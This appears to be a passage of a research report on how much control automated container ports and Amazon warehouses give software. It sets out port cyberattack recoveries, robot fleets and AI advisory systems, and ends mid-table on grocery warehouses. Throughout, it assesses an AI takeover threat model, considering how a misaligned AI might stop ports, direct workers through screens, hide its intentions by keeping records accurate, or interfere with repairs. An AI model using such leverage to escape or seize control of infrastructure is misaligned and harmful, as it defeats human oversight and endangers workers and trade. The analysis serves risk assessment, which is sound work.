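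Automating container terminals can be difficult even for a company committed to it, as HHLA's experience in Hamburg shows. Its container traffic in the city fell by 7.7% in the first nine months of 2026, and operating profit from its container business roughly halved, according to *Hamburg terminal disruptions hit throughput* (Strong, 2026). The introduction of more automation was one cause, along with strikes, bad weather and shifts in trade, but the published figures don't separate their effects. HHLA's chief executive said the company was concentrating on "stabilising automated processes", and it has rescheduled some of its automation projects.

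The strikes are informative in their own right. A terminal that could run without people would lose nothing when they walked out.

Ports may still hand over more control. Better software could close the gap in speed, and a terminal built around driverless vehicles is unlikely to go back to drivers. But the pressure on ports has been weaker than the hand-over argument suggests, and it has acted over decades.

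### The United States, China and Singapore

GAO compared the ten largest US container ports with ten large foreign ones, including Rotterdam, Shanghai, Singapore and Dubai. It counted a port as having a technology if at least one of its terminals had it as of June 2023.

| Technology | US ports | Foreign ports |
|---|---|---|
| Automated gates | 10 | 10 |
| AI or machine learning | 5 | 10 |
| Digital twin (a live software model of the port) | 1 | 9 |
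| Automated or remote-controlled yard cranes | 4 | 9 |
| Driverless vehicles between quay and yard | 1 | 7 |
| Automated straddle carriers | 1 | 0 |
| Remote-controlled quay cranes | 0 | 6 |

US ports are as automated as the foreign ports at the gate, but less so closer to the ship. The comparison exaggerates the gap because GAO chose the foreign ports from among the world's 21 busiest, and most terminals outside the US aren't automated either. Terminals within the same port can also differ widely, which the figures don't show. Of Long Beach's five container terminals, two used at least four of the technologies GAO examined and three used fewer.

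The people GAO interviewed attributed the difference partly to volume and partly to labour agreements, some of which reserve certain jobs for union members or set a minimum number of workers. Automation was later one of the disputes behind a strike by 45,000 US dockworkers in October 2024, according to The Diplomat's *To Outcompete China, the US Must Automate Maritime Supply Chains*.

The Diplomat's opinion piece from early 2025 credits China with 18 automated container terminals and another 27 under construction or being upgraded. If the 18 meet Rodrigue's definition, they are about a quarter of the world total. The 27 may not all add to the count, since some could be upgrades to terminals that are already automated. China's Ministry of Transport issued guidelines in 2023 that include automated transfer and stacking of containers among the aims for 2027, according to *Collaborative scheduling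 of dual-trolley quay cranes and AGVs via speed-control strategy*, an engineering paper on port vehicles.

Singapore's Tuas Port is already the world's largest fully automated container terminal, and work on it will continue into the 2040s, according to Strong (2026) in *Cisco and PSA advance smart port resilience*. Much of Singapore's traffic consists of containers moving from one ship to another, which suits automation because those containers never have to be moved on or off trucks. Officials told GAO that these ship-to-ship transfers were a key consideration in their decision to automate.

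### One terminal at a time

According to GAO, the terminal operating system communicates with all the equipment in a terminal and directs its movements. Its role is roughly that of the Job Manager in the Kiva warehouse. If the system stops, the cranes and vehicles receive no instructions.

This kind of central control is much more common than automated machinery. Notteboom and colleagues write that software has managed container yards for decades, and a terminal where people drive every vehicle can still rely on it to direct the drivers. The 9% in Rodrigue's census therefore understates how many terminals a software failure could stop. It is closer to the share with machines that an AI could move without a driver's cooperation, though at the semi-automated majority of these terminals, those machines would be little more than the stacking cranes.

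The operating system normally covers only one terminal. The terminal next door may belong to another company and have different equipment and a different degree of automation. Many ports also have a port community system, a platform on which shipping lines, truckers, railways and terminals exchange data, such as when a container will be ready. It covers more organisations, but its main purpose is to share this data rather than control cranes.

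Ownership is far more concentrated than control. The 19 largest international terminal operators handled 49.9% of the world's container traffic in 2025, according to Drewry figures in PortNews' *19 global terminal operators lift market share to 49.9% in 2025* (2026). The biggest, Singapore's PSA International, handled 69.9 million TEU out of 994 million, or about 7%. Drewry assigns traffic by ownership, so a company that owns half of a terminal gets credit for half its traffic, whoever runs the cranes.

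Equipment makers also supply many ports. According to an article in The Diplomat, one Chinese manufacturer, ZPMC, made up to 80% of large US port cranes. But the terminal that buys a crane, not the manufacturer, decides which containers it lifts.

A single control point that directed machines at several ports would offer much more leverage than control of a single terminal. GAO, HHLA and the textbook chapters describe control at the level of the terminal, and none mentions a control room or program that runs cranes in more than one port. HHLA's remote drivers work in an office building at the same terminal as their cranes. A multi-port arrangement could still exist, and remote operation makes one easier to imagine, since a driver who works from a screen doesn't have to be near the crane.

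Common ownership could still matter if companies willingly handed control to an AI. An operator with dozens of terminals might standardise by putting the same AI in charge of scheduling at all of them, but it would have to do so terminal by terminal, with different equipment, partners and labour agreements at each.

### What ports use AI for

Automated terminals run mostly on conventional scheduling software, and ports are adding newer kinds of AI around it. Boston Consulting Group and TIC4.0, a terminal industry body, surveyed 103 experts worldwide about this in research published in November 2026. Bylett (2026), in *AI commercial returns questioned…*, reports that 44% of companies were expanding their use of AI or had reached a more advanced stage.

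The most common uses of AI do not involve operating cranes. Of the companies that replied, 62% were using AI, or exploring its use, to extract information from shipping documents, and 48% to predict when equipment would need maintenance. These figures could include companies that have only discussed using AI. The obstacle respondents named most often was doubt about whether AI would pay for itself (41%), followed by the quality of their data and the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems.

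The research also found AI being used to plan cargo and to dispatch equipment, which means choosing which machine does each job. Dispatch matters most here because it puts AI in the control layer. Bylett gives no percentage for dispatch, so it's unclear how many terminals use AI this way. It's also unclear whether a person confirms the AI's choices.

China's transport ministry has announced 22 AI projects for ports and shipping, ten aimed at efficiency, nine at safety and three at cutting carbon emissions. The operator of Shanghai's port says AI has cut the time to fix equipment faults by an average of 20%. It also uses AI to help plan where containers go on a ship, and it intends to introduce similar systems at its older terminals.

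PSA and the technology company Cisco are developing a platform for Tuas that would collect live data from the port's software, networks and other infrastructure in one place. AI would work out which systems a fault affected, look for the cause and recommend a repair, but the technical team would still decide what to do. The platform is at the trial stage. According to the hand-over argument, it would eventually make the repairs itself, but PSA has announced no such step.

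### The five questions, answered for a port

1. How much of the work do machines do? At the ten or so completely automated terminals, they make nearly all the moves between the ship and the truck, some of them with a remote driver. At about nine in ten main terminals, people still drive the cranes and vehicles.

2. How many machines does one control point direct? It can direct every crane and vehicle in a terminal, which makes a terminal easy to stop from the centre. The published accounts don't extend that to a second port.

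3. What can those machines physically do? They are immensely strong and very limited. One of HHLA's new quay cranes weighs 1,650 tonnes and can lift 80 tonnes to a height of more than 40 metres, so a bad movement could easily kill someone. But it can't leave the quay, and automated yards keep people behind fences. One operator told GAO that its terminal used to have two or three injuries a month and had had none in the months since it automated its yard cranes. The people most exposed are those who still work close to the machines, such as lashers, mechanics and truck drivers. As for useful work, the machines can move a container full of tools or spare parts, but they can't open it.

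4. Which steps need a person? Lashing, repairs, odd-sized cargo and driving the truck all do. Lashing is probably the tightest limit, because a ship with unsecured containers on deck can't safely put to sea. An AI in charge of the cranes could rearrange the yard for a while without anyone's help, but it couldn't keep trade moving.

5. How fast can people stop the system, or carry on by hand? Stopping it should be the easy part, given how many ordinary things already do so. Carrying on depends on what the terminal has kept. HHLA's converted rail crane still has a working cab, while its new quay cranes operate only by remote control. Even a yard full of drivers and conventional cranes needs a record of where each container is, and at a modern terminal that record is in the software. A truck driver who has come for one box among thousands can't collect it until somebody finds it.

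## Three port shutdowns and how they ended

In June 2017, malicious software stopped or slowed 17 terminals belonging to the Danish shipping group Maersk. In July 2023, criminals attacked the terminal operating system at Nagoya, Japan's largest port, with ransomware, which scrambles data so that the attacker can demand money to restore it. Truck drivers could not deliver or collect containers there for more than two days. Four months later, DP World closed its four container terminals in Australia after detecting a break-in to its computer network. A fourth case, at South Africa's state-owned operator Transnet, began on 4 December 2026, and Transnet was still recovering four days later.

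Nobody has blamed an AI for any of these attacks, but they show what a port can still do without its software and how people get it working again.

### Working from paper

The most detailed record is *コンテナターミナルにおける情報セキュリティ対策等検討委員会 取りまとめ*, the final report of a committee that Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) set up after the Nagoya attack. Five terminals and a central truck gate shared one system, which stopped at about 06:30 on 4 July. An hour later, a printer produced a ransom demand. The last three terminals reopened at 18:15 on 6 July, about 60 hours after the system stopped.

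The stoppage held up about 20,000 containers at the gate, by the committee's estimate, but staff kept loading and unloading ships by working from printouts of the jobs. This was slow and disrupted the schedules of 37 ships, with delays of up to about a day, but no ship is thought to have skipped the port.

The committee praised the staff for this, but noted that they could do it only because some of them had worked at the port before it had the software. It also recorded the view that a port can't realistically prepare to do everything by hand. CISA's worry about lost manual skills applies here, because the people who remember the old methods will eventually retire.

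The shutdown at DP World's terminals also affected trucks more than ships. According to The Conversation, Blake Tierney, one of the company's directors, said workers could still take containers off ships, but the land side was closed. A likely reason is that containers come off a ship in a planned order, while each truck driver needs one particular container. But workers can keep unloading ships by hand only until the yard fills up with containers that trucks can't collect.

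Some ports have kept their gates open too. After a cyberattack in August 2026, North Carolina's port authority kept its three sites on a normal schedule by processing cargo manually, though it warned customers to expect delays, The Record reported. These ports are fairly small. MLIT's committee thought that some container terminals handle too much information for people to do the software's work.

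### How far one failure spread

A terminal operating system normally covers one terminal, but all of these stoppages spread further. Nagoya's terminals shared a system. Maersk's terminals were in several countries but shared the company's wider computer network. Sterling and Saul's *Cyber Attack Hits 17 APM Container Terminals* reported that the attack hit two terminals in Rotterdam and 15 elsewhere. Maersk's terminal business ran 76 terminals at the time, according to Reuters' *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks* (2017), so the attack reached between a fifth and a quarter of them.

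Some of the 17 terminals stayed partly open. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* describes "shutdowns or severe slowdowns" at terminals including those in Los Angeles, Mobile and Nhava Sheva in India. Some had to find extra space for export containers because staff couldn't look up the bookings.

Transnet's case is the clearest example of one software failure stopping cranes in different cities. Transnet found malicious software in Navis, one of its terminal operating systems, and isolated the system. Isolating it disrupted all five of the company's container terminals, according to *Supply chain backlogs amid Transnet security incident* (Malinga, 2026). Media reports placed the terminals in Durban, Cape Town, Gqeberha and nearby Ngqura. Another company's terminal in Durban kept working because it had separate systems.

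Terminals in different cities can depend on the same computers, so disabling those computers can stop service at several ports at once, but there may be no control room that can run all their cranes. The Durban terminal that kept working shows that incompatible systems, though usually a nuisance, can limit a failure.

None of these shutdowns required automated cranes. When Maersk's Los Angeles terminal stopped or slowed in 2017, its quay cranes must have had drivers in the cabs, since the largest US ports still had no remote-controlled quay cranes in 2023.

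### How long recovery took

| Stoppage | Terminals affected | Recovery | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, June 2017 | 17 | Still restoring systems after six days | More than a fifth of its terminals |
| Nagoya, July 2023 | 5 | All open after 59 hours 45 minutes | The port handles about 10% of Japan's trade by value |
| DP World Australia, November 2023 | 4 | All open after about three days | About 40% of Australia's container trade |
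| Transnet, December 2026 | 5 | All working after four days, at about 70% of capacity | All the container terminals it runs |

The ports' shares of trade make the shutdowns look more alarming than they should. TechSpot's figure for Nagoya describes the port's normal business. Some reports say DP World handles 40% of all goods entering and leaving Australia, but The Conversation's narrower figure for container trade is more plausible, since the country exports a lot of ore and coal in bulk. Three days of that container traffic is about 0.3% of Australia's annual container trade, and most of it would have been delayed rather than lost.

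A short delay can still be expensive for businesses waiting for goods. Toyota paused work at four sites during the Nagoya stoppage, and clothing deliveries were late. MLIT's report gives no total cost. Maersk estimated its loss at $250–300 million, according to *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017). That figure is a poor guide to the cost of closing 17 terminals, because most of the damage was to Maersk's shipping line, which for a while could not accept new orders electronically.

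Restoring the servers took only about half of Nagoya's recovery time. Technicians had restored them all by noon on 5 July, 29 and a half hours after the failure, but then found malicious software in the restored copies and worked through the night to remove it. Two parts of the system then failed to exchange data. After technicians fixed that, staff compared the records with the containers actually in the yard, and each terminal reopened when it was ready. About 60 people worked on re-entering lost data, according to MSSP Alert. Inquirer Technology's *Japan’s largest port resumes operations after cyberattack* (2023) reported that the port association paid no ransom.

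Transnet was similarly cautious. It planned to bring back two terminals at a time and check the system and its data at every stage, according to allAfrica's *Transnet Port Terminals Recovers Navis System, Begins Phased Restoration of Terminals* (2026). Gibson (2026) reported in *Transnet Port Terminals resumes container operations* that ships were loading and unloading at all the terminals by 8 December, but Transnet had not yet reconnected its customers' systems. A backlog of trucks and ships also remains after the fault is fixed. DP World expected to move about 5,000 containers out of its terminals on the day they reopened.

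Checking whether the port's systems were safe to reconnect would probably be harder if it had shut down because its managers distrusted an AI. The technicians at Nagoya could scan for known malicious programs and count containers, but neither test would show whether an AI that had kept perfect records was safe. The port could go back to older software if it still had some that worked with its equipment.

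There is no good evidence on whether automated terminals recover more slowly. MLIT's report gives a restart time for each terminal in Nagoya but does not identify which are automated. The first reopened at 15:00 and the last at 18:15, but this gap would be weak evidence anyway because all the terminals had been waiting for the same software. Comparisons between attacks are no better, because the damage and the preparations differed.

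Automation probably affects how a port gets through a shutdown. A person can drive a conventional vehicle using a printed list, but a driverless vehicle with no cab has no place for a driver. An automated yard might need less checking afterwards, though, because no driver could have left a container in the wrong place.

### Stopping a port and operating one

None of the reports on these four cases describes an attacker taking control of a crane or vehicle. MLIT's account of Nagoya is detailed enough that it would probably have included an attacker controlling a crane. There is much less evidence on Transnet because investigators had barely started.

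Other recorded cyberattacks on ports have also mostly caused disruption. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Port Cyberattacks, 2011-2023* gives a 2020 attack on Iran's Shahid Rajaee port as its main example of cyberwarfare, and attributes it to Israel. Even in this case, it describes the aim as disrupting the port. This doesn't rule out a takeover of port machinery, and MLIT's committee advised operators to check whether their software could give an intruder control of connected equipment.

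An attacker can stop a port without controlling its machines, and may only need to provoke the operator into shutting it down. In all three cases, the operator's own defence caused at least part of the stoppage. DP World cut its internet connection to contain the break-in, which closed its ports, according to Cyber Daily. Maersk shut down some systems as a precaution, one of its executives told Reuters (2017), and Transnet isolated Navis.

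Managers were willing to disconnect important systems within hours, even though they lost business by doing so. That is reassuring if the fear is that an AI would misuse the cranes, but it doesn't protect against a stoppage.

A port needs accurate records to operate, and ransomware makes those records inaccessible to everyone. If the Nagoya attackers had somehow gained control of the cranes too, they would have had as much trouble finding a container as the port did.

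### What the attackers wanted

The criminals who attacked Nagoya wanted money, so they had to announce themselves. The software that struck Maersk also displayed a demand for $300, but money was probably not the main purpose. The CIA attributed that attack to hackers connected to Russian military intelligence, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. The motive of Transnet's attackers is still unknown. Noëlle Van der Waag-Cowling, a Stellenbosch University researcher, said it was too early to tell whether they wanted data or disruption, according to ABC News' *South Africa's ports operator races to restore container terminal operations after cyberattack* (2026).

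A misaligned AI might want to keep using the port, which would give it good reason to keep the records accurate, keep the trucks moving and leave no ransom note. These cases are therefore fairly good evidence about a sudden stoppage but poor evidence about the gradual hand-over that Christiano and the MIRI author describe.

A capable AI could make even a stoppage harder to end, because it might try to interfere with the repairs. The malicious software at Nagoya did not respond to the people removing it. The ports could also get help because the rest of the world was working normally. Nagoya's operators could call the police and the companies that had built and maintained their system, and Transnet brought in outside specialists. If many ports lost their software on the same day, they would compete for the same few experts.

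## Amazon's fulfilment network

Amazon builds its own warehouse robots, writes the software that directs them and runs the buildings where they work. Few ports have a single company doing all three. If any company could direct a very large number of machines from one place, Amazon would be a likely candidate. Christiano also used its warehouses as an example of something people rely on without understanding, though Amazon has since published a good deal about how they work.

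Many of the robots descend from the Kiva system. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 for about $775 million, according to the technology publication BTW Media. Kiva had sold its robots to other companies, but Amazon has kept them mainly for itself.

### The route of one paperback

By the time a customer orders a paperback from Amazon, a warehouse worker has probably taken a copy from a plastic crate and found room for it in a pod, a fabric bookcase about 2.5 metres tall. Amazon divides its pods into compartments about a foot square, which hold up to ten items on average and have elastic bands across the front to stop things falling out. Amazon calls the job of filling pods stowing, and people do it more than 14 billion times a year, according to *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025).

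The paperback may sit beside a toy or a bottle of shampoo. Amazon mixes products so that workers can fill the pods more tightly, and it scatters copies of a popular item so that one is quicker to reach. As a result, only the software has a record of where the book is.

When the order comes in, software chooses a warehouse to ship it from. Another program decides which copy to take from which pod, as *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2023) describes. A robot called Hercules, which works much like the Kiva robots, then brings the pod to a station. According to Amazon's guide to its robots, Hercules can carry 1,250 pounds (about 570 kilograms) and finds its way by reading markers on the floor. A worker at the station finds the paperback and moves it to another crate, which goes to be packed.

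A person or a machine may pack the book. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a site with automated packaging machines that can handle more than a million items a day.

Machines can handle the book more easily once it is in a package, because a package has a label and a fairly predictable shape. A robotic arm called Robin lifts packages from a pile with suction cups and places them on small wheeled robots. Each robot carries one package across a sorting floor and unloads it at the right chute with a built-in conveyor belt. Another arm, Cardinal, puts heavier packages into carts, and a robot called Proteus takes carts to the loading dock. Not every building has all of these machines.

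Amazon says robots help to complete 75% of customer orders. BTW Media points out that this figure does not measure how much work the robots do. A paperback order that robots helped with would count towards the 75% even if people had stowed, picked and packed the book.

People also keep the robots moving. A 2019 MIT project with Amazon Robotics studied what goes wrong on a robot floor. According to BTW Media, it found fallen products, spills, broken-down robots and dirty floor markers. To deal with any of these safely, workers may have to close an area much larger than the problem itself. Other robots then have to go around it, and pickers elsewhere may have to wait for pods. Fortune (2024) described a worker using a joystick to drive a malfunctioning robot.

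Automation creates some work for people. Amazon says its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, which is its newest type, needs 30% more people in maintenance, reliability and engineering.

### A million robots and a few thousand arms

Amazon deployed its millionth robot in mid-2025. The company said its robots worked at more than 300 sites, an average of about 3,300 per site. In October 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026) gave the same round number, which gives little idea of how fast the fleet is growing. It also reported more than 1.5 million full-time and part-time employees.

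Scott Dresser, a vice president in charge of Amazon's robotics business, said in an interview published by Ars Technica on 12 October 2026 that most of the company's robots move things from place to place, and only a few thousand are arms that can grasp products or packages. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (Zhong, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports the interview and adds that Amazon expected to more than double its number of arms during 2026.

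Robotic arms are therefore probably less than 1% of the fleet. Some of them, like Robin, handle only packages, so even fewer can take a product off a shelf. So the warning from Vermeer and colleagues about a software update applies to very few of Amazon's million robots.

Staffing has still fallen, to an average of about 670 employees per Amazon facility in 2024, the lowest in at least 16 years, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by GeekWire. Over a decade, packages shipped per employee each year rose from 175 to nearly 3,870. Opening many small sites would also lower the average number of employees, so robots may not explain all of the change. Even in 2024, a typical building had hundreds of people in it.

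### What DeepFleet predicts

DeepFleet, Amazon's set of AI models for robot traffic, is the clearest case of learned software coming close to controlling a large fleet. The models treat a warehouse floor as a set of points with permitted moves between them. A robot can go forward, turn, load, unload or wait. A model predicts what the robots will do next from their recent positions, headings, destinations and loads. It builds up a forecast by using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

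Amazon's researchers tried four model designs, which differ mainly in how much of the floor the model takes into account. They tested each model's forecasts of the next 60 seconds on seven days of records from seven floors that they had left out of the training data.

| Design | What the model works from | Parameters | Training data | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot and its nearest neighbours | 97 million | 5 million robot-hours | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
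| Robot-floor | Each robot, plus the whole floor | 840 million | 700,000 robot-hours | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The whole floor as a series of images | 900 million | 3 million robot-hours | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | The floor as a network of connected points | 13 million | 2 million robot-hours | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The position error is the average distance between a robot's predicted and actual paths, after the researchers aligned the two in time as well as they could.

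Congestion is the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

congestion = (actual travel time − travel time with no interference) ÷ actual travel time

If trips that would take 80 seconds on a clear floor actually take 100, congestion is 20%. With an error of 3.4%, the robot-centric model would have forecast about 19.3% or 20.7%. The image-floor model's error is equivalent to forecasting nearly three times the real congestion, and the robots in its forecasts sometimes jumped across the floor from one second to the next.

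The robot-centric model did best on most measures, although the robot-floor model better predicted when robots would load and unload. The comparison is rough because the models differed widely in size and training data. Still, a model can seemingly forecast traffic well from what is happening around each robot, without processing the whole floor at once. Larger versions of the two most promising designs did better than smaller ones. The researchers estimated that they could train a graph-floor model with a billion parameters in a few weeks on a small cluster of advanced chips, so cost is unlikely to limit this work.

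*DeepFleet* tests only prediction. The robot-centric model was trained to imitate the robots by giving a high probability to what they had actually done, so a perfect imitator would reproduce the existing traffic, including its jams. Amazon would have to act on the forecasts to improve the traffic, and the researchers leave that for future work.

Amazon said in 2025 that DeepFleet would coordinate its robots and cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. BTW Media notes that the company has not published a comparison of travel times with and without DeepFleet. An earlier Amazon system, which predicted delays, made route planning 4.4% more efficient, but only in simulation. The 10% figure is plausible, and Amazon may have good internal evidence for it.

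A forecast that planners consult leaves the existing software in charge, while a model that coordinates robots is part of the control layer. If Amazon's description is accurate, the company is handing part of that layer to a model. The robots' sensors and built-in controllers would still have to prevent collisions when a forecast was wrong.

### One floor or the whole network?

The DeepFleet research paper describes coordinating the robots on each warehouse floor separately, with models that forecast one floor at a time. There would be little point in coordinating across sites, since a robot in Japan can't get in the way of one in Louisiana. When Amazon said that DeepFleet would coordinate robots "across our fulfillment network", it probably meant that it intends to use the same software in many buildings, not that a single program would move a million robots.

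Software makes other decisions across the network, choosing which warehouse ships each order and therefore how much work each building gets. Amazon's cloud computing service helps store and process data from the robots, but BTW Media found too little published information to tell which warehouse functions depend on the cloud. It is unclear whether a software failure would stay in one building or spread, as the failures at Maersk and Transnet did.

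Common ownership matters more here than in ports, where partners and equipment differ between terminals. Amazon's buildings vary in layout and contain several generations of robots, but its researchers have already trained models on data from many of the buildings. The company could probably extend a system that worked well in one warehouse to hundreds of others without outside permission.

### Taking an item off a crowded shelf

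Picking is still the most obvious limit on automation, and Amazon has tested a robot for it. *Vulcan Pick* (Park, Kulick and colleagues) reports on a trial in a working warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025. The robot operated for about six hours each weekday and processed more than 12,000 requests.

Cameras first photograph the pods, and software checks whether the robot could identify the requested item, reach it without moving others, get it past the lip and frame of the compartment, and hold it by suction. Requests that fail any check go to a human picker. For the rest, a Hercules brings the pod to the robot's station, where one arm pulls the elastic bands aside and another draws the item onto a conveyor. A third arm places it in a crate.

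The detailed results cover January to March 2025. The station received 6,561 requests and attempted to extract the item in 5,157 cases. It succeeded 4,690 times, or in 90.9% of attempts and 71.5% of requests. Most of the requests that did not lead to an attempt ended because the system could not confidently identify the item or find a safe way to grip it.

The 71.5% figure is the better guide to whether robots could fill orders alone. The other percentage is also fair, because refusing a risky pick is sensible and an engineer who wants to improve the gripper needs to know how often it works. But even 71.5% overstates the share of all requests the robot could fill, because the software had already removed those it judged too hard. Park and colleagues say the system can handle up to 80% of customer requests. If 80% passed the check and the robot completed 71.5% of those, people would still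 pick more than four items in ten.

In about two-thirds of the failed attempts, the robot missed the item. In another quarter, it pulled out a neighbouring item along with the right one. It also had trouble with products that differ only slightly, such as black and white earbuds in the same packaging. After any failure, the software passed the request to a person, and a mobile robot had to take the pod to another station. Park and colleagues warn that these extra trips could add to congestion, so handling failures could slow down the transport work that machines already do well.

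Vulcan is nevertheless a large improvement on earlier picking robots. In Amazon's 2017 robotics competition, the winning team's robot succeeded in 72% of its grasps. It faced 32 items, half of which the team had been able to study in advance, whereas Vulcan works in a building with millions of products that change constantly. Vulcan's success rate rose from 86% to 91% when a camera tracked the item during the pick so that the arm could adjust.

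Vulcan's score is also close to those of arms with easier jobs. Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025) studied an Amazon arm that takes items from piles in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*. It succeeded about 11 times for every failure. In a large test of Robin, the best method succeeded 93.7% of the time. Those arms can start with whichever object looks easiest to lift, while Vulcan has to find the one the customer ordered.

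### Putting items away

The stowing robot can choose which item to put where, but it has to make room in a compartment that may already be nearly full. It pushes the existing contents aside with a thin metal plank. Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 stowing attempts in a working warehouse, and human observers checked every outcome.

| Outcome | Attempts | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
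| Item stored correctly | 85,859 | Nothing |
| Robot could not fit the item in, but kept hold of it | 9,311 | The item can go back in the queue |
| An item fell to the floor | 3,767 | A person deals with it |
| An item was damaged | 244 | A person deals with it |
| Another defect, such as an item sticking out | 819 | Someone should correct it |

The robot succeeded about 91% of the time when there was already enough space, and 67% of the time when it had to sweep other items aside.

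In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, almost as many as the 243 stowed by people working on the same floor. At that speed, the study's defect rate would mean about a dozen problems an hour for each robot. Damage was rare, but even a low rate is expensive at Amazon's volume. If robots did all 14 billion stows a year and damaged 0.24% of the items, they would damage about 34 million.

People also handle every item before it reaches the robot. A worker takes the item out of its crate, checks that it is undamaged and suitable for the robot, and places it on a conveyor. One worker can supply three robots, which could save a lot of labour.

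Amazon wants its stowing robot to handle 80% of items and leave the rest to people. Robots get the highest and lowest shelves so that workers can avoid ladders and crouching. Hudson and colleagues estimate that leaving only the top rows to robots would make the human stowers 4.5% faster. This division of labour makes commercial sense and gives Amazon less reason to solve the hardest cases, which an AI would have to solve to run a warehouse without people.

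The picking and stowing results are from 2025 or earlier, and the robots may have improved since then. Dresser expects Amazon to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

Amazon's progress with robot arms has been uneven. In October 2025 it introduced Blue Jay, a system of several arms that could pick, stow and consolidate about three-quarters of the types of item Amazon stores. The company had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). The Robot Report says the project lasted only six months. Amazon says it will keep using the underlying technology, so the withdrawal is better evidence about this design than about robot arms in general.

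### AI that advises managers

Project Eluna is much closer than DeepFleet to the kind of AI the warnings are about. Greenawalt describes it as an agentic system that reasons about problems in a warehouse and recommends actions. It combines past and current data from across a building so managers don't have to watch dozens of screens. Amazon planned to try it at a warehouse in Tennessee over the 2025 holiday season, starting with package sorting.

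Managers decide whether to follow Eluna's advice, and nothing Amazon has published about Eluna suggests that it can act without a manager. But the managers only approve actions, and approval is the kind of human step a company can most easily remove.

One of Amazon's sample questions for Eluna is "Where should we shift people to avoid a bottleneck?" Managers who followed the answer would move workers, who can do the jobs that robots can't. Software already has some influence over these workers. Wilkins reports that Brad Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University, told Ars Technica that Amazon's robots can dictate the pace of work. An AI that managers trusted could therefore direct a whole warehouse without any more robot arms.

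An AI might be able to control warehouse work even when people have to do it, because a picker who follows instructions from a screen has little reason to ask who or what wrote them. But workers can notice strange instructions, complain or walk out, and the AI would need their cooperation every day.

Amazon presented a new version of its Proteus warehouse robot in London on 4 June 2026, and people can tell it what to do in plain language (Dent, *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*, 2026). This brings language models closer to the machines themselves. Amazon plans to introduce the new version in Europe in 2027 (Tech Times, *Amazon Unveils Conversational Proteus Warehouse Robot in €10B Europe Push*, 2026).

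Amazon was already calling Proteus "fully autonomous" in 2025, meaning that the robot can find its own way among people, while Hercules has to stay on a restricted floor. Plain-language control makes Proteus easier to use for people, and potentially for other AI systems, but doesn't enable it to grasp objects. Its ability to work in the same space as people matters more for physical leverage.

### The plan to automate 75%

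In October 2025, the New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents about the company's automation plans. According to Fortune (2025), the documents showed that robots could let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people it would otherwise need in the US by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item. Amazon reportedly aimed to automate 75% of its operations, and the New York Times wrote that the company was close to replacing more than half a million jobs.

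The 160,000 figure counts people Amazon would not hire, rather than employees it would dismiss. It equals about 13% of the company's workforce, which Fortune puts at nearly 1.2 million. The 75% target is harder to interpret without a definition of "operations", because a warehouse could automate three-quarters of its tasks and still need a human picker for every order.

Amazon's executives usually answer such concerns by distinguishing tasks from workers. Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, said at a Fortune event in London earlier in 2025 that the robots would replace tasks that people have long done, but not long-serving workers. In 2024 he called the idea that people are pitted against machines a "myth", and dismissed talk of "lights out" warehouses, which would run without people. His assurances are compatible with the leaked plan, because a company can keep its existing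 staff and still hire far fewer people.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in 2026 that robots would make deliveries faster, lower costs and reduce strains and injuries, according to The Robot Report. The financial benefit is hard for outsiders to check because Amazon is the main customer for its own robots and its accounts, as BTW Media points out, don't separate the cost of buying, powering and repairing them.

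Competition seems to be pushing Amazon towards automation more strongly than it has pushed ports. Mobile robots save workers miles of walking, and the company is expanding its use of robotic arms even though the stowing robot was slightly slower than people. That supports part of the hand-over argument. But even the leaked target would leave a quarter of operations to people, and the published trials suggest that this quarter would include some of the most awkward handling tasks.

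### The five questions, answered for Amazon

1. How much of the work do machines do? In a robotic warehouse, they do most of the carrying and some of the sorting and packing. People still do most of the stowing and picking.

2. How many machines does one control point direct? The published research describes control of one floor at a time, and a large site can have thousands of robots. That is far more machines than a port terminal has. Amazon also makes some decisions for the whole network, including where to send orders, but no published account describes a program that steers robots in several buildings.

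3. What can those machines physically do? Hercules is strong enough to hurt someone, and a similar robot called Titan can lift twice as much, but both work on floors that people don't normally enter. Proteus and some of the arms work closer to people. For useful work, the network offers something that a port doesn't, because it can find one particular tool or spare part among millions of products. An AI wouldn't need to take over a warehouse to benefit from that, though. If it had money, it could place an order.

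4. Which steps need a person? A person has to deal with the items that robots refuse or drop, clear the floor and make repairs. Even the stowing robot depends on someone to unpack and check each item. These jobs are spread throughout the building, so removing any one of them would not let it run alone.

5. How fast can people stop the system, or carry on by hand? Staff already close parts of a floor when they need to walk in, so stopping robots is a normal part of the job. Working without the software would be very hard, because the products are mixed together in thousands of similar pods. Amazon's best reserve is probably its other warehouses. If a paperback is stuck on a floor that has stopped, another building may have a copy.

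## Grocery warehouses and shared suppliers

Few companies could build their own warehouse robots on Amazon's scale. Most buy them, often from a supplier that also sells to their competitors, so one supplier's software may run in several companies' warehouses. Two such suppliers, Ocado in Britain and Symbotic in the US, have equipped large warehouses for some of the world's biggest grocers.

### How many warehouses have robots

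The best estimate comes from Prologis' *Applied Automation in the Warehouse Boosts Value Across Stakeholders*. Prologis is a landlord with interests in about 1.3 billion square feet of warehouses and other logistics property in 20 countries.

| Share of modern US logistics buildings | Around 2020 | 2025 | Space added each year |
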